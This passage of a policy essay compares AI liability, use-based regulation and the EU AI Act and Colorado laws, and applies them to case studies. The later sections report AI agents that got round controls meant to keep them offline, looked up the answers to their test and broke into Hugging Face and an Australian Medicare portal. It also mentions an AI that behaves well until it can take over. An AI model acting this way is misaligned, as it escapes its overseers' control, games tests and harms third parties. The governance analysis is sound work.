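Liability can affect how fast companies develop AI even though courts don't set the speed. If racing adds L to the damages a company can expect to pay, then the payoffs for companies A and B in the earlier table fall by L for each company that races.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 − L |
| **A races** | A gets 4 − L, B gets 0 | A gets 2 − L, B gets 2 − L |

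If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 − L by racing, so pacing is better when L is above 1. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 − L by racing, so pacing is better when L is above 2. When L is between 1 and 2, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. When L is above 2, each company does better by pacing, whatever the other does.

Suppose each point is worth $1 billion, and racing raises the chance of an accident that does $60 billion of damage from 1% to 5%. If courts would certainly make the company pay, L is 4% of $60 billion, or 2.4 points, and both companies pace. If a plaintiff has only an even chance of winning, because nobody knows whether a model is a product or what reasonable care means, L falls to 1.2 points, and each company will pace only if it trusts the other to do the same.

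This is the best argument for Zuckerberg's view. If the law were clear and plaintiffs could prove their cases, companies would slow down to the extent that speed was dangerous. No official would have to choose a compute threshold or an end date, and a company that found a cheap way to make its models safe could go as fast as it liked. But his claim depends on L being large enough, and the courts have not yet settled the basic questions.

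Liability also affects companies unevenly, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose A is rich enough to pay $60 billion, so its L is 4% of that, or 2.4. B is a start-up worth $5 billion, so its L is at most 4% of $5 billion, or 0.2. B will race whatever A does, and A will pace and get nothing. In this case the law slows A and gives the lead to B, which has less to lose.

Delay has a similar effect. A company that expects the AI race to be over in two years may not care much about a judgment it would have to pay in ten.

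Liability also tends to affect release more than training. An unreleased model can't injure a customer, so a developer might spend longer testing one model before release while training the next at full speed. Damages for attacks by AI agents during testing would extend liability to some of the work done before release, if the victims can prove their claims.

### Harm too large to pay for

Liability works least well for the disasters that pause advocates fear most. If racing adds a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, because its shareholders owe nothing more once it is bankrupt. Its own expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion.

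Society should be willing to spend up to $10 billion to remove this risk, while the company would spend only $1 billion. In the payoff table, L falls from 10 to 1. At that value, a company whose rival paces does just as well by racing as by pacing, so mutual pacing is no longer secure. Lawsuits could not hold a company liable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

Insurance usually helps when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, as with compulsory cover for drivers, but it may not be available for AI catastrophes. Platkin LLP pointed out that Anthropic, in its amended securities filing of 10 November, warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry can cover. This warning is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's confidence in liability, because if insurers together can't pay for a catastrophe, a single AI company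 can't either.

### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make AI companies pay for the risk of catastrophe. A court would award the victims ordinary compensation and add *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, if the accident showed that the company had also risked a disaster too large to pay for.

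In the example above, the company would not have to pay $9 billion of the expected loss. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a punitive award of $90 billion for that accident would add the missing $9 billion to the company's expected costs. A company worth $1 trillion could pay that award.

This works only if the smaller accident is likely enough, which with these numbers means a chance of at least 0.9%. If the chance were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, which the company could not pay either. Some dangers might give no such warning. For example, an AI system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take over would give the courts nothing to punish beforehand.

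A second difficulty is estimating the risk. Some experts think the chance of catastrophe is 10% and others think it is one in 100,000. If a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of harm, the expected loss is $1 trillion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. A jury would have to choose between these figures after hearing each side's paid experts.

American law would also have to change. California, like many states, allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, and Weil would drop such requirements. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, a $90 billion award would be 900 times the compensation. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), however, the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation,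 partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. Weil's awards would extend that reasoning much further, since courts would be punishing a company for a risk to the whole world in a case brought by a few people.

Companies facing such awards under Weil's system would have a strong reason to hide small accidents, so rules on reporting and whistleblowers would matter more. SB 53 would need to cover near misses much better than it does.

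Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with the harm their models could do. Insurers would have to judge each model's danger before its developer could go ahead, and would lose money if they underestimated it. But if Anthropic is right about the insurance industry, no insurer could offer enough cover for the most dangerous models. A strict insurance requirement would then in effect be a pause, because companies couldn't build those models until someone could show they were safe enough to insure.

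## Rules that attach to the use

Lawsuits depend on victims knowing something went wrong. A woman whose job application scored 58 out of 100, on a system that hid everyone below 60 from the recruiter, will probably get only a polite rejection. *Use-based regulation* suits cases like hers better. Its rules depend on what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, and they apply whether or not anyone can prove an injury. They usually cover small companies and small models too.

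The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious law of this kind. It bans a few uses, sets long lists of duties for others that it calls "high-risk", and requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. Most other uses, such as spam filters and video games, carry no special duties.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Since February 2025 the Act has banned several uses of AI, including predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime and building facial recognition databases from photos scraped off the internet. It also bans using software to infer people's emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop could still use the same software to test how customers react to a display, subject to other rules.

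Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the bans, a company may not sell a system intended for making such material, or one that foreseeably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A customer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material, even if the company sold the system illegally.

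A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs independent safety checks, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and courts and elections.

### One hiring system under the AI Act

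A hypothetical software firm with 40 employees uses a frontier developer's language model to build a tool that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys the tool to choose whom to interview.

Filtering applications and evaluating candidates are on the high-risk list. The Act exempts some tools that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as converting CVs into one format, but never a tool that profiles people. This tool profiles applicants by scoring each one, so it is high-risk.

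The software firm is the *provider*, the Act's word for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. It has to:

- identify and reduce the tool's risks for as long as it is on sale;
- check the data it used to train and test the tool for errors and bias;
- design the tool so that it keeps logs and a person can overrule it;
- write instructions that state how accurate the tool is and where it fails;
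- document all this, declare that the tool complies, and register it in an EU database;
- monitor how the tool performs after the sale and report serious incidents.

For a hiring tool the firm judges its own compliance, and no outside inspector has to approve the tool before it goes on sale.

The supermarket is the deployer and has the shorter list of duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the firm's instructions and give a competent person the authority to oversee the tool. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If it has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the firm and the authorities. An applicant can also ask the supermarket to explain what part the score played in a decision that significantly affected her.

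National authorities can demand documents from both companies, order the firm to fix the tool, and take it off the market. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, and a software firm with a turnover of €5 million could owe €150,000. On paper, both companies answer to a forum that meets every part of Bovens's definition.

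### The delay until December 2027

The hiring rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force six days earlier, postponed them by 16 months, as the National Law Review noted. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* is the source for most of the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
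| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; fines for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses on the list, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

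The main reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate, for example, but a software firm needs to know how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. A firm that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. National governments were also late setting up the authorities that would check compliance.

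Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had merely bought itself time and left the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay seems reasonable, since it would be unfair to fine a firm for failing a test that nobody had written. But it also means that the largest part of the world's best-known use-based law has no enforcement record more than two years after the law came into force. Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely on older discrimination and data protection laws.

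### The case for regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the 2023 pause letter. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. They argue that most risks arise when organisations put AI to use, and that people can best control those risks at that stage.

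Narayanan and Kapoor's simplest example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into revealing a password. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish fraud from marketing, because the text may be identical. But the email provider can see that the same sender wrote to 50,000 strangers and linked to a fake bank. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model.

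They also describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its signals was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Discovering this required knowing how hospitals work. A medical regulator is better placed to ask the right question than an office that specialises in training runs.

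A deployer's choices can make the same model fair or unfair. Suppose men score slightly higher than women on the hiring tool, on average, for reasons unrelated to the job. With a low cut-off, 50% of men and 42% of women get an interview, so women succeed 84% as often as men. With a high cut-off, the figures might be 10% and 7%, so women succeed 70% as often. American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign. The supermarket can cross that line by raising the cut-off, without the developer changing the model or knowing about it.

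Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate how people use models but not how they are developed, because licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting.

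Use-based rules also have the advantage of not needing a compute threshold. The hiring rules cover a tool built on a distilled model, a Chinese open-weight model or a model that costs almost nothing to run, all of which company-based regulation can miss.

The argument for regulating use works well for hiring and medicine, where an identifiable organisation makes a decision about an identifiable person. It works less well where there is no responsible deployer to regulate. A criminal who downloads an open-weight model to attack a hospital's computers, for example, is unlikely to obey a rule that requires users to keep logs. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the hospital's defences, which is sensible but leaves the hospital paying for them.

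### How Colorado repealed its law before it started

Colorado passed the first broad American law of this kind in May 2024. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differences in how AI systems treat people based on traits such as race or sex. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and complete yearly impact assessments.

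Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026. In April, xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, its first intervention against a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

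A replacement bill appeared on 1 May and became law on 14 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also drops the risk programmes and impact assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, counted among the old law's heaviest burdens.

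The remaining rules mostly give people rights to information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. An employer whose hiring tool materially influences its decisions must say so publicly and, within 30 days, explain the tool's role to a rejected applicant. The applicant can correct false facts about herself, but not the tool's score, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Discrimination law still applies, and an employer cannot use its reliance on the tool as a defence.

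The politics of the repeal should worry supporters of use-based rules. SB 53 imposes its main duties on a handful of rich companies, whereas Colorado's old law would have affected employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals across the state. A rule that applies to so many parties creates many opponents. The lawsuit by xAI, a frontier developer, also shows that such companies do not always prefer use-based rules.

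### Who checks, and with what money

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new law. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must give the company 60 days to correct it before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, less than an eighth of the salary Karpf quoted for an entry-level job at Anthropic, and assumed that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

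With so little money, the attorney general will have to choose cases carefully. When his department published draft rules in October, it said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that this promise would not bind the department later. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

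New York City's hiring law has been in force longer, and its record is poor. Since July 2023, employers who rely heavily on automated hiring tools have had to publish an independent bias audit and notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Each employer decides whether its tool matters enough to count, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was exempt or ignored the law. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

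Complaints are a bad way to find violations that victims cannot see. To find out whether hiring tools discriminate, a regulator has to ask employers for their data, which takes staff.

Any use-based law also has to define the use, and companies can reorganise their work to fall outside the definition. Zweifel-Keegan explained that California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's but cover a system only if it replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by having a recruiter who understands the scores, examines the other evidence and has the authority to overrule the system. Colorado's draft rules are harder to avoid, because they presume that a score affected the decision if the recruiter saw it and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw complained that this penalises accuracy, since a careful recruiter will often agree with a good tool. That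 is true, but without some presumption an employer could pay someone to approve every result without reviewing it. The draft lets employers rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the case independently, which seems a fair compromise.

### Dividing responsibility for an unfair score

When the hiring tool gives women lower scores, any of several parties may be at fault. The language model may have learned from old texts that managers are men. The software firm may have trained the tool on a client's past hires; an experimental Amazon system trained on past hires learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The supermarket may have set the cut-off too high, or its recruiter may never have looked beyond the score.

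| Party | What it controls | Main duties under the AI Act | Main duties under Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and general behaviour | Information for firms that build on the model | None, unless it offers the model for such decisions |
| Application builder | The scoring method, its tests and its instructions | The provider's full list | Documentation and notice of important updates |
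| Deployer | The cut-off, and who reviews the scores | Oversight, logs, telling applicants | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
| User (the recruiter) | Whether to look beyond the score | None personally | None personally |

The division of duties broadly follows control, but it gives the most powerful company in the chain the least to do. A developer can also shift more of the work to its customers. If the supermarket skips the software firm and asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes a provider itself, a possibility that Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* mentions. The supermarket then takes on all the duties that the 40-person firm would have had. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into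 a high-risk one.

Colorado's law has a similar exception for chatbots that are not marketed or intended for important decisions about people and whose acceptable-use policies forbid that use. An employer who ignores the policy probably becomes a deployer, but the developer owes that employer no documentation. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can therefore use its terms to leave a 20-person dental practice with most of the responsibility.

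Critics of the AI companies anticipated this in April 2023, when Timnit Gebru and other researchers joined the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, in urging the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development and not only where people apply it. They wanted to prevent developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Critics who say pause proposals divert attention from the companies could say the same of a law that regulates only the use of AI.

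Moving the burden can also waste money. If 10,000 employers use tools built on one model and each spends €5,000 looking for the same hidden bias, they spend €50 million, while the developer might find it for €1 million. The employers may not be able to find it at all. Crenshaw argued that deployers with many suppliers often cannot trace where a supplier's data came from, and asked Colorado not to presume that they know. The Chamber wanted lighter duties for deployers, but its argument equally supports heavier duties on suppliers.

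Developers cannot do everything, because they never see the supermarket's cut-off. Each duty should go to whoever can perform it most easily, and deployers should have the means to perform theirs. The EU took a step in that direction with an amendment in 2026. An employer needs data on ethnicity to find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but European law tightly restricts the use of such data. Providers of high-risk systems could already use it where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and the amendment extended that permission to deployers.

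Colorado also protects deployers by dividing fault in a discrimination case according to each company's share, and a contract cannot make the supermarket pay for the developer's own wrongdoing. But a developer that met its documentation duties is not liable for uses it never intended, so the sentence in the developer's terms still protects it.

American courts may apply older laws to the suppliers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software sued Workday instead of the employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants.

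### Models that nobody has put to use

The most serious weakness of use-based regulation is that it doesn't cover models in training. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Colorado excludes companies that develop a system only for research or for their own internal purposes, as long as they don't offer it to others for important decisions. Even the new European ban on sexual images lets companies develop the technical ability to make such images, and applies only when companies sell or deploy a system.

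Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or diagnosing patients, would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing those agents itself, and no list of high-risk uses includes testing. No list includes writing the next model's code, so the rules would not cover automated AI research either, which is the main worry of those who want pacing.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to check that an AI system performs well on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so people should notice that a system is dangerous before it has much power. That reasonably describes how a bank or hospital behaves, but nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with power over Hugging Face's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so accepting their argument does not mean ignoring what happens inside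 AI companies.

### Europe's separate duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI almost entirely by its use. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and it did not fit this approach because a model that can do nearly anything has no specific intended purpose to classify. Firms that built on such models would also have had to meet the high-risk rules without knowing how the models worked. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy still wanted the Act to regulate applications and leave models to codes of conduct. An association of small technology companies objected that this would shift the cost of compliance onto its members. The final Act included binding duties for model providers.

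Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- tell firms that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Most open-weight developers are exempt from the first two. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if it is above a compute threshold.

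A voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply with the Act. It treats loss of control and cyberattacks as systemic risks, and it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt, so it is better suited to near misses than SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, as following an official standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write such a standard for models.

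Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers, and it can order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. These duties depend little on how a model is used and resemble company-based regulation, although the law began as use-based regulation.

The Act's duties also apply closer to the training stage. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends, and the Commission expects it to manage systemic risks from the start of the main training run. But the duties depend on the developer placing the model on the European market. The Act's introduction suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside them if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect anyone's rights. If a model used internally writes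 most of the next Claude, a regulator could argue that it is essential to a product, while its developer could reply that customers never use it.

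## Three cases under four approaches

The model that did most of the hacking in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that no customer ever used, so the incident is a hard test for rules that apply only once a company sells a product or a customer uses one. Judging those rules on this incident alone would be unfair, because a pause looks just as weak against an employer's biased hiring tool or a chatbot that harms a user.

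### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion, and the company then used other AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

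The intruder's agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and searched for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems, saw a limited amount of internal data and copied four private code repositories. The prototype was responsible for most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

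OpenAI's own timeline includes several earlier warnings:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
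- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. By the next day it had connected its agents with Hugging Face's announcement, and it told Hugging Face.
- On 21 July OpenAI told the public, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". But ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited a Reuters report that the company did not know about it until Hugging Face went public. The timeline partly supports both versions. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert of 19 July, but by then the break-in had been over for six days and Hugging Face had already announced it.

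OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. People there knew weeks beforehand that agents were getting past their controls, although OpenAI maintains that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone knew about Hugging Face before 20 July. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, but the account of what its staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

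### Who has demanded answers

Other technology executives soon demanded more details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. By early August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena.

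On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California court. Lotz (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST wants an order barring the company from knowingly breaking into computers or causing a break-in. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes the order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI said the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

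LASST has to show that it lost money or property. It argues that it had to divert staff and resources to respond to the incident, and California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST will probably have more trouble proving what OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The alerts of June and July support that claim, but OpenAI could have known that agents were misbehaving on its own servers without knowing that they were inside somebody else's.

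A California law that took effect in 2026 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. It doesn't solve the intent problem, because proof that someone at OpenAI had the required knowledge is still needed.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

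OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)).

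OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, and then knew for at least 29 more without telling the victim. On 28 July it had said it would keep notifying the owners of services where its models had used exposed credentials, so it already accepted that it should tell victims. It told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, but Hugging Face had already gone public.

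A 15-day deadline like the one in California's SB 53 would have required a report by 27 August, if the law had covered the incident. It would have shortened the second part of the delay but not the first, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. A company that never searched its old runs would not have to report incidents it had missed in them. The report would also have gone to California instead of Canberra. A better rule would make developers look for break-ins by their own agents and tell the victims directly. Governments would also need to read their email sooner.

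### The break-ins under the four approaches

If a government had enforced a pause with inspectors and fines before OpenAI trained the prototype, most of the attack on Hugging Face would not have happened. None of the other approaches would guarantee that. But if the pause had begun in June, OpenAI could have stopped training the prototype and kept testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been available in either case. After the attack, OpenAI would have had to show inspectors only that its training was legal.

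Pacing with embedded evaluators might have done more at that stage. An evaluator who saw the alert of 27 June could have disagreed with the staff who let the test continue, and would not have had to meet OpenAI's deadlines. This is far from certain, because a small team cannot read every alert and an evaluator might have agreed that the activity looked harmless. Without the power to stop the test, an evaluator who disagreed could only have complained.

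Of the company rules, SB 53 was already in force, so California could seek a fine if OpenAI had broken its own safety framework. But Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report, according to Mission Local.

LawAI, which analyses AI law, reached a similar view. Only one of SB 53's four incident categories came close to covering the attack. That category is for models that deceive their developers, and LawAI thought the attack might meet part of its definition. The category excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour, but the Medicare agent was researching medical spending, so OpenAI could hardly say it had designed the task to provoke a break-in. Still, getting past a control isn't necessarily deception, and a reporting duty that depends on the difference will miss serious incidents.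 The gap also matters outside California because, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) noted, the state's choices affect AI governance elsewhere.

Other rules for companies could fit better. The European code of practice's five-day reporting deadline might have covered an attack involving a model already on sale, but perhaps not an attack by an unreleased prototype alone. Amodei's November principles would go further by requiring OpenAI to assess the prototype before using it internally and letting the government block that use.

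Product law would have required only reasonable care beforehand, but it would allow the most searching questions afterwards. A lawyer could ask why OpenAI restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. OpenAI would presumably answer that it had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and that the agents then found a new one. That argument has merit, and a jury could accept or reject it. Product liability would probably not apply, since nobody had sold the prototype.

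Somebody also has to sue, and Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, may prefer to cooperate. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", and the two companies have worked together since the attack. The Medicare breach did little measurable damage, so a claim for compensation might not be worth the lawyers' fees. If neither victim sues, regulators and groups like LASST will have to ask the questions.

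Neither researching medical spending nor testing a model is on the list of high-risk uses, so the use rules would have required nothing before either break-in and would have given nobody a reason to question OpenAI.

### A chatbot that harms a user

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son before his death in 2025. A pause like the one requested in 2023 would not cover a chatbot already released. SB 53 would not help much either, because a single death is far below its threshold for a catastrophic risk.

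Product law is the natural fit, and plaintiffs are using it. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reported that Paul Hebert sued OpenAI and Altman in May 2026 for psychological harm, alleging that the company had not responded to four suicide notifications. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight attorneys general filed separate state lawsuits on 14 October, but shared lawyers and long identical passages. They also counted five private complaints. The company must explain its design and warnings to a court, which can award damages or order changes, but it is hard to prove that the chatbot caused the harm.

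Use rules can also work here if legislators write them for chatbots. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. The law took effect after Adam Raine died, and a company may dispute whether a general-purpose assistant is a companion chatbot.

One of the chatbot cases now includes a demand for a pause. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman under the state's consumer protection statute (Florida Attorney General), seeking remedies that include an order to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC). Lotz reported that Uthmeier later asked a court, on 28 September, to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. That would be a drastic remedy for misleading marketing, and a narrower order about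 the chatbot would fit the alleged harm better.

### A biased hiring tool

The four approaches give almost the opposite results for the supermarket's hiring tool as for the break-ins. A pause would leave the tool running, since the software firm can build it on an existing model. A rule aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier developers would not apply to the software firm or the supermarket. Product liability is a poor fit because a missed interview is neither a physical injury nor property damage, so the applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

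The EU's rules on AI use would hold both companies accountable for the tool, but only from December 2027. The model's developer would have to explain the least, even if its model caused the bias.

### The results in one table

The pause in the table is required by law and verified by inspectors. The company rules are those in SB 53, and the product-law rows include consumer protection law.

| Case | Approach | Required beforehand | Who explains, and who judges | Possible sanction | What it would miss |
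|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into computers | Pause | No training above the limit | OpenAI, to inspectors, about its training | Penalties for illegal training | Tests of models that already exist |
| | Company rules | A safety framework that covers internal use | OpenAI, to the attorney general and a court, if it broke the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Probably both incidents, as far as reporting goes |
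| | Product law | Reasonable care | OpenAI, to regulators and courts | Damages or court orders | Cases where nobody sues or can prove knowledge |
| | Use rules | Nothing | Nobody | None | Both incidents |
| A chatbot harms a user | Pause | Nothing, if the chatbot is already on sale | Nobody | None | The chatbot's design |
| | Company rules | A framework for catastrophic risks | Nobody, for one user's injury | None for that injury | Harm to one person at a time |
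| | Product law | A safe design, adequate warnings and honest marketing | The developer, to a court | Damages, court orders or state penalties | Harm that nobody can trace to the chatbot |
| | Use rules | A suicide procedure, in California | The operator, to a court | Damages or court orders | Chatbots outside the legal definition |
| A hiring tool is biased | Pause | Nothing | Nobody | None | The whole problem |
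| | Company rules | Nothing about hiring bias | Nobody | None | The software firm and the employer |
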